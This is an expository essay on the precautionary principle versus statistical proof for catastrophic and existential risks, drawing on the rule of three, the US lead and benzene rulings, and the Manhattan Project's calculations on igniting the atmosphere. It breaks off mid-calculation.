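# Precaution and Statistical Proof as Standards for Acting on Catastrophic Risks

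## The two standards and why extinction strains both

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with threats that science has not yet settled. Under all of them, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a serious threat, and under some, the threat itself is a reason to take them. The rival standard, statistical proof, requires data showing the danger before adopting a measure that costs money, restricts liberty or gives up a useful technology. Such data could be observed frequencies, trial results, or a significant association between a cause and a harm. The two standards have conflicted in debates over benzene, the first atomic bomb, genetically modified crops and, in 2026, artificial intelligence.

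Many of these disputes concerned harms that people could count, such as cancers among factory workers. An existential risk, by contrast, is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree even about which dangers qualify. Scouras, in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls it careless to describe nuclear war as existential, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, write that nuclear weapons clearly pose an existential threat.

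### Weak and strong precaution

Calls for precaution grew partly out of regulatory failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance of harm because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it forbids states to cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It rules out one reason for delay but requires no particular action. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much for what it achieves, and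 the principle does not specify how much evidence, short of full certainty, is enough.

The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. In a statement printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement has no clause about cost-effectiveness, applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The organisers complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people to prove what had injured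 them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof means that a proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, just as an opponent previously had to show harm up to some threshold. It rejects the reading, common among critics, that a company must prove its product safe beyond all doubt, which would stop nearly everything. The encyclopedia's reading seems right, but it shifts the dispute to where the threshold lies. The philosopher Christian Munthe (2020) argues in *Precautionary Principle* that any measure that reduces one risk brings costs and risks of its own, so a defensible principle has to specify how much of each is acceptable.

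One use of the precautionary principle is as a rule for choosing what to do. The usual candidate is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. To avoid such choices, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Extinction meets the third condition better than anything else could, but the dispute is usually about the fourth, whether a given extinction scenario is realistic.

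As a rule for weighing evidence, precaution means that officials should lean towards believing in a danger, or build a margin into their methods. Toxicologists, for example, take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, before applying it to people. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object to giving extra weight to alarming evidence as a general policy, because people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will end up with a distorted picture. One reply is that regulators and scientists have different aims, and that a regulator can act as if a substance were dangerous without believing that it is.

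As a procedural rule, the precautionary principle determines who must provide what evidence, which affects firms' incentives even before anyone reaches a decision. A firm that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it. If the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise, the firm may do better by not studying it. One proposal splits the burden by requiring those who want to restrict an activity to offer at least some evidence of serious harm, and those who want to continue it to supply information about it.

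### What a statistical test can establish

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that two things, such as a solvent and a disease, have no connection. The analyst calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption were true. If the probability is below a significance level fixed beforehand, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the association significant. The level is 5% by convention, though analysts sometimes choose others.

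Suppose a disease strikes 1 person in 100 over ten years, and a factory exposes 200 workers to a new solvent. If the solvent is harmless, about two of them will fall ill anyway. Five cases would narrowly fail the test, because chance alone produces five or more about 5.2% of the time. Six cases would pass, because chance produces six or more only 1.6% of the time.

The test can produce a false positive (type I error), which is a finding of danger where there is none, or a false negative (type II error), which is a failure to find a danger that exists. The significance level limits the rate of false positives but not the rate of false negatives, which depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. If the solvent doubles the risk, the 200 workers will have four cases on average, and six or more only about 21% of the time. The study's power is therefore about 21%,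 and it would miss a doubling of the disease nearly four times out of five. With 2,000 workers, the power rises above 95%. "No significant effect" can thus mean that a substance is probably harmless or that the study had little chance of detecting harm, and readers can tell which only if they know the study's power.

Scientists have a good reason to guard mainly against false positives. An accepted false claim distorts later work, while an effect that one study misses can turn up in the next. But when a regulator misses a poison, people remain exposed to it until the error is found. American judges had to decide how far the harm from each kind of error should determine the standard of proof in cases about leaded petrol and benzene.

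### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of probability

Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Under ignorance, the chooser doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Real cases tend to fall between these states, because people usually have some sense of what is likely, but one too vague to state as a precise probability.

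The word "probability" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes, among other concepts, a physical probability, which does not depend on what anyone thinks, from an agent's degree of confidence. The chance that a radium atom decays within a year is roughly 0.0004, and a physicist can check this against the frequency of decay in a large sample of atoms. When someone gives a 50% chance to heads after a coin has landed under a hand, the outcome is already settled, so the number measures how strongly that person expects heads or, as Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* has it, the odds at which that person would bet.

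Only probability understood as a degree of belief applies directly to an event that can happen once, because a frequency requires a series of similar cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the rate of human extinction from past human extinctions, because there are none. The first would also leave no one to record it. Anyone who insists on a statistically significant association between some activity and extinction is therefore asking for data that cannot arrive in time to be useful.

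Nuclear war poses a milder version of the same problem. In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies found that future risk is easy to estimate from frequencies when statistical data are plentiful and reliable. The committee also found that there is little direct evidence about the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and that expert judgement, with all its biases, is often the only thing available.

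### The rule of three

A record without disasters does carry some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the chance of the event in a single trial. The chance of getting through one trial without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that sits at all comfortably with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

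(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials with no event, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of the event is about 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications to apply the rule. For published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, they calculated upper bounds on the risk ranging from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. A technique with a high rate of fatal injury could therefore still show no such deaths in a small series.

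If we treat each year as a trial, eighty years without a nuclear war give an upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75%, on the yearly risk. That is little comfort, since a yearly risk that high would make a war almost certain within a century. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million years without a war, which is longer than the roughly two million years the genus *Homo* has existed.

It is easy to misread the bound as an estimate. The figure of 3.75% marks the point at which a run of 80 quiet years starts to look like an implausible stroke of luck, and every lower figure fits the record as well or better:

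| True yearly risk | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 3.75% | about 5% |
| 1% | about 45% |
| 0.1% | about 92% |
| One in a million | about 99.99% |

If one person thinks the yearly risk is 1% and another thinks it is one in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. The run of years without a catastrophe is little more than twice as likely under the lower estimate, so it gives neither person much reason to change their mind.

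The derivation also assumes that the years are independent and equally risky, which is plainly a simplification for nuclear war. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long written on nuclear risk, thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reasoning that nobody knows when the next such month will come. If the risk does vary, the clean record limits only its past average.

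Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied the same reasoning to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. With a constant rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*), and they asked which rates would make such a long survival very unlikely. They concluded that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested whether the record misleads because only survivors can observe it (a bias that matters again for particle colliders) and found that this changed the bounds little under most models. But the result covers only hazards that earlier humans faced too. For a technology three years old, *n* is 3 and the exact bound is a yearly risk of 63%, so surviving those three years provides no reassurance.

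Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief raise a different objection, that the rule ignores what people already know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Almost no radiologist would have thought such a high risk likely beforehand. Winkler and his colleagues instead start from a prior (a probability distribution that states one's beliefs before the data come in) centred on the old agent's risk. They estimate a risk of 0.022% for the next patient, with 95% confidence that the true risk is below 0.11%.

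This is a fair criticism, but it helps less with extinction than with contrast agents. The radiologist's prior rests on long experience with a similar product, and no one has such experience with human extinction. There is also no neutral prior to fall back on. Winkler and colleagues tried several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative, and for the same 167 patients the upper bound ranged from practically zero to 1.8%. When the data contain no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

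Their paper also shows that a high, supposedly "conservative" estimate can make a danger look smaller. The newborn daughter of one of the three, James Smith, was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule of three's upper bound is used as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. Their full analysis gave 5.3%.

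### Evidence short of the event

We can learn about disasters from near misses as well as by counting the disasters themselves. Before July 2000 no passenger had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde, and by that measure it was the safest aircraft in the world. But Hellman points out that Concorde's tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. The crash that July began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. Hellman likewise treats the nuclear record as a series of near misses that got part of the way to war, and puts the yearly risk at around 1%.

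The method is sensible, but it still depends on judgement. Data on burst tyres come from real flights, whereas the later steps towards a nuclear war have never happened. In 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly gave orders to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him down. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that it would have been used, but admits that no precise figure is possible. Other experts can reach a very different number from the same episode. Scouras describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive, ranging from zero to certainty. The National Academies committee doubted that a single overall figure is of much use for policy, and thought risk analysis more helpful on narrower questions, such as which of two designs is safer.

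Extinction risks are a problem for strong precaution too. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely it might be. Munthe objects that every available option carries some slight risk of extermination, so the ban cannot help anyone choose between them. The rule of three is also a problem for a softer version, which requires the proponent to show that the risk is acceptably small. If the proof has to come from a track record, no new technology could supply it, just as no opponent could supply a significant number of extinctions. Under so strict a standard, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, so assigning the burden decides the case before anyone has examined the particular danger.

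Both sides can usually cite some evidence, such as theory, experiments on parts of the problem, analogies with older technologies, near misses, and expert judgement. They disagree about which kinds of evidence count, how much is enough to justify a costly measure, and who has to produce it.

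## American rulings on leaded petrol and benzene

In the 1970s two American agencies restricted chemicals before anyone had measured the harm they did at everyday doses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the lead in petrol and won in court in 1976. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the permitted level of benzene in workplaces and lost in court in 1980. The judges in the two cases disagreed less than the outcomes suggest, although the first ruling appears to favour precaution and the second proof.

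### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead compounds to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. The dispute over leaded petrol was about whether lead from exhaust did harm when added to the lead people already took in from food and old paint. Nobody denied that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that people absorb some of it by breathing. In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon, in steps over five years.

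The Clean Air Act let the EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. In the first *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The panel required factual evidence that lead from exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount was a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population.

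The full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) and reversed the result by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion held that a person can be in danger without ever coming to harm, so the EPA could act on a "significant risk". Wright also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that the harm must at least be probable. Danger depends on both probability and severity, he reasoned, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a lesser one. But the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and Wright cited an earlier case in which the court had found the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident too low to need more than minimal study.

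The EPA first calculated how much lead in the air would bring a person's blood to the agency's warning level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams. A volunteer had reached that level by swallowing 600 micrograms of lead a day, of which the body absorbs about a tenth, or 60 micrograms. An ordinary diet could supply 30 of those 60. A man who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it would absorb the other 30 if the air held 5 micrograms per cubic metre, as it did in parts of several large cities. Surveys gave weaker support, since blood lead rose with air lead within cities but not between them, perhaps because diets differed. Two laboratory experiments that took account of diet found absorption close to the calculated amounts. Wright called the studies "inconclusive but suggestive" and let the EPA rely on them together. He added that the court might well have upheld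 a decision not to regulate.

Better proof was hard to get. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, and the harm might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed the same air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically poison volunteers to get results sooner. Ethyl objected that plagues and storms, unlike exhaust lead, have known victims. Wright answered that an unprecedented threat has no past victims but can still be harmful. His answer alone gives no reason to believe that any particular threat is real, but there was toxicological evidence that lead was dangerous.

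Wright also wrote in a footnote that scientists accept a fact only when the probability of error is below 5%, so that scientific fact is "at least 95% certain", while a civil jury needs only 51%. The contrast between science and law is useful, but the statistics are wrong. The 5% is how often a test would find an effect when none exists, not the probability that a given finding is wrong. If the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with, a significant result may still be more likely false than true.

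Later evidence favoured the EPA. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead in the United States had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in the use of lead in petrol. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount much further, as Judge Silberman recounted in a later opinion for the same court. American health authorities now use 3.5 micrograms as their reference level for children, less than a tenth of the figure the manufacturers had attacked as unproven.

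### Benzene in the workplace

Benzene is a solvent and a constituent of petrol. By the mid-1970s, studies of heavily exposed workers had shown that it causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The new limit would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. The agency estimated that employers would have to spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that.

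There was little evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 ppm or below. At two Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubber-based wrapping, seven of 748 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 1.4. Researchers first estimated the exposures at 0 to 15 ppm, but levels turned out to have reached hundreds of ppm at times. The Dow Chemical Company found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm.

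Both results would easily pass a 5% test, since chance alone would produce such an excess about once in 1,600 studies for Pliofilm and once in 900 for Dow. But the doubts were about doses and other possible causes, which a significance test cannot settle. Nobody knew the Ohio workers' doses. Dow's researchers thought that the three men had probably handled other carcinogens, and the researchers had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

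OSHA's policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. It did not try to estimate the risk at 10 ppm. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure, partly because it thought the exposure data were too poor for such a calculation.

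In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, as no opinion won a majority. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. Without that requirement, he argued, the agency could impose enormous costs for little benefit, because there were thousands of known or suspected workplace carcinogens.

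Stevens used "significant" to mean large enough to matter, not statistically significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was, in his view, clearly insignificant. He thought a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. The industry's own estimate of two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers was near the upper end, at about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career.

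Stevens did not require anything close to scientific certainty. The Supreme Court plurality allowed OSHA to use conservative assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientists supported them, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". The agency could also set a limit of, for example, 5 ppm, monitor workers exposed to less, and lower the limit if they fell ill. Justice Lewis Powell would have accepted expert opinion where nobody could calculate the risk, but he wanted the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits. The plurality left that question open. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits.

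The two rulings are therefore largely compatible. The EPA had found a significant risk from lead, and the judges allowed it to rely on suggestive evidence. OSHA had made no such finding about benzene, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the evidence could have supported one. The clearest conflict was over the burden of proof, which OSHA had placed on industry and the plurality returned to the agency.

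OSHA turned out to be right about benzene. By the mid-1980s the D.C. Circuit, in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed. In 1987 Robert Rinsky and colleagues published a fuller study of the Ohio workers that estimated each man's exposure. They calculated that forty years of exposure at 10 ppm would multiply the odds of dying from leukaemia by about 155, and forty years at 1 ppm by 1.7. Critics replied that the real exposures had been higher, which would make benzene less potent than the study implied. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in September 1987. It estimated that a working life at 10 ppm would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 ppm. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan (1989) estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during the nine-year delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people.

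### What a study of a thousand workers can detect

Even a well-run study might have missed a serious danger at low doses. Suppose that 1,000 workers would normally have one case of leukaemia between them during a study, and that exposure doubles this to two. Researchers can choose how many cases will count as an alarm:

| Cases needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if the exposure is harmless | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
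|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |

If one case is expected among 1,000 workers, a test at the 5% level requires four, because three or more would occur by chance 8% of the time. Such a study would detect a true doubling of the risk only about 14% of the time. With 10,000 workers and ten expected cases, the test requires 16 and would detect a doubling about 84% of the time. OSHA's rule would have reduced exposure for only 552 workers in the petrochemical industry and 300 in benzene production. A study of either group that found no significant increase would have provided almost no evidence of safety.

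Both agencies distrusted negative studies. OSHA openly held them to higher standards than positive ones, and the EPA discounted a survey of seven cities that found few adults with high blood lead. Discounting a negative study is reasonable if it is small or badly confounded, but as a general policy it is open to Harris and Holm's objection to discounting the evidence on one side. Reporting each study's statistical power would be fairer.

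### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Someone has to choose a row in the table, and the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the same is true whenever a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

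Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and a scientist who declares it "safe" has to guess how people will use it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and held that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting any further claim about it.

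Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She showed that scientists risk error long before they reach a final probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver from a dioxin experiment counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer will raise more false alarms, while one who does not will miss more real tumours. Researchers must then choose a model to estimate the effect of low doses from that of high ones. The probability that officials receive therefore already depends on these choices.

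Gregor Betz argues that scientists can escape the problem by hedging, for instance by publishing all the counts or a range of results. This works up to a point, but an honest range may be too wide to settle anything, as with the estimate of 30 to 490 deaths from the delay over benzene. Jeffrey seems right that an official, not a toxicologist, should decide how much risk workers must bear. Douglas adds that the official also needs to know which assumptions produced the number. Stevens's rule on conservative assumptions is a legal compromise, since it lets an agency favour safety when interpreting the data but requires support from reputable scientists.

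### A threshold based on costs

If a probability is available, a simple rule follows. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of a measure that removes the danger completely. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the cost is *C* whether or not the danger was real. The measure is worth taking when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

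If the loss is twice the cost of acting, acting is justified only if the danger is more likely than not. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a probability above 0.1% is enough. For a measure that only lowers the probability from *p* to *q*, the test becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*. American judges already knew the idea from negligence law, where Learned Hand used the same inequality in 1947. Wright came close to it when he wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm.

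A 5% significance level differs from this kind of threshold because it stays the same whether a measure costs a thousand dollars or a billion, and because it is not a probability of danger. Suppose, for the 1,000 workers above, that experts initially give a 10% chance that the exposure doubles the risk of leukaemia. Three cases then appear, which is not statistically significant. But three cases are about 2.9 times as likely if the risk has doubled as if it has not, so the probability of danger rises from 10% to about 25%. If the loss is twenty times the cost of prevention, acting is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 5%. Acting was therefore worthwhile before the study, and the study strengthens the case for it despite the non-significant result. If only one case had appeared, the probability would have been about 7.6%, still above the threshold.

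The rule can also count against precaution. The industry estimated that the benzene limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years, which put its recurring costs alone at about $100 million for each death prevented. OSHA disputed the estimate, and the rule cannot be applied without a usable value for *p*. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. OSHA had also banned skin contact with benzene, although studies disagreed about whether the skin absorbs it and an expert testified that a simple test would settle the matter. When a test is quick and inexpensive, running it first may be better than acting immediately or doing nothing.

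### Late lessons and false alarms

Supporters of precaution often appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined fourteen hazards where warnings came long before effective action. It dated the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The report noted that the costs of prevention are visible, immediate and borne by particular people, while the costs of inaction are usually more diffuse and arrive later. A chapter of the 2013 sequel, *More or less precaution?*, also blamed scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a causal link.

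These cases show that waiting for proof can kill people. Nearly all of them concern dangers that turned out to be real, so they cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings are right. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this limitation and included a study of false alarms in the sequel.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They checked each one against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

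Only four of the 88 cases passed: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did not return. About a third of the cases were real dangers, such as acid rain. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled for another third, including cancer from mobile phones. Most of the others were alarms on which no government had acted, dangers that critics had defined too narrowly, or measures that traded one risk for another.

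The review usefully corrects critics who list acid rain as a hoax. But its conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers goes further than its method allows. The 88 cases came from lists that critics of regulation had compiled, so they are not a sample of precautionary measures, and nobody knows how many such measures there were. Its definition of a false alarm also excludes cases with unsettled evidence, which makes false alarms hard to find. The definition leaves out excessive measures against small but real risks, as well as scares that did harm without regulation, such as the false link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, after which fewer British parents vaccinated their children.

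A count of false alarms would not show whether the decisions were bad. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to swine flu vaccine after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in which one man died. The campaign vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Earlier pandemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, the spending was justified if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. The true threshold was higher, because no vaccine works perfectly and this one caused some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until the danger was clearer, which might have been the best choice. Still, an official who sensibly acts on 3% risks will raise a false alarm about 97 times out of 100, so a record with hardly any false alarms could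 mean that governments act too late.

### The European Commission's version of precaution

In February 2000 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. The Commission described precaution as a way of managing risk after scientists have looked for a danger. Officials should first identify a potentially harmful effect and get as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the evidence remains inconclusive, they may act. Their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with measures in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence comes in. They should also weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The Commission rejected zero risk as a general aim, as Stevens had.

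The Benzene ruling and the Commission differ mainly in what an authority must show before it acts. The ruling required OSHA to find that the risk was probably significant. The Commission allowed action while the size of the risk was still unknown, but asked that the measure be provisional and that someone be responsible for producing the missing evidence. European law already required companies to show that drugs, pesticides and food additives were safe before selling them. For other products, the Commission left the burden of proof to be decided case by case. It called the acceptable level of risk a political decision. The American position also varies by statute, and Stevens noted that Congress had placed the burden on industry for some toxic substances.

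In practice, American and European regulators have been about equally cautious. James Hammitt and colleagues (2005) drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000, because famous cases may not be representative. They compared European and American rules on each risk from 1970 to 2004 and found little overall difference in strictness, though Europe became slightly more precautionary relative to the United States in the later years.

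## Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air

From 1942 on, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, worried about the danger that Rudner mentioned. They feared that an explosion might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans and kill everyone. There had been no earlier atomic explosions from which to estimate the risk, so they had to rely on calculation.

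### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei release energy when they join, which is called fusion. But nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they are extremely hot.

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They hoped that a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller asked whether it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

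In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan published a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", which soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bethe believed that Compton never saw either calculation and that Compton kept worrying.

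By the Trinity test in July 1945, the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicists knew more about how a fireball loses energy than about how fusion in the air might produce it. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of the energy lost as radiation. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, hold that the physicists could not yet rule out ignition.

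Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the air, and that his only worry at Trinity was a component he had helped design. Teller, a little more guarded, wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the air would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that it had, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

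### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They finished it in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it may differ in places from the wartime calculations. They started from the principle that any fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

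The three physicists concentrated on nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei yield more energy than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Most other outcomes release less, but they assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

The rate of fusion depends on the cross-section, the effective target size one nucleus presents to another. The physicists had no measurement of it, so they used the physical size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that any two nuclei that touch will fuse. In one version of the calculation, they applied this assumption even to slow collisions, in which electrical repulsion would keep almost all the nuclei apart.

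The hot region also loses energy through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and these electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and the region cools. The report again used an assumption that made ignition more likely in its calculation, namely that all the energy from fusion went to the nuclei first. This kept the electrons cooler, so they radiated less.

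Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the "safety factor", fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The three physicists found this disquieting, but 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the heated air at only a few million degrees, where few nitrogen nuclei can overcome their repulsion.

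A bomb would also have to heat enough air. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres, so it would escape from a much smaller hot region and take its energy with it. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, and a kilogram of fully fissioned fuel releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take

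(15 × 4 × 10³¹) / (5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.2 million kilograms.

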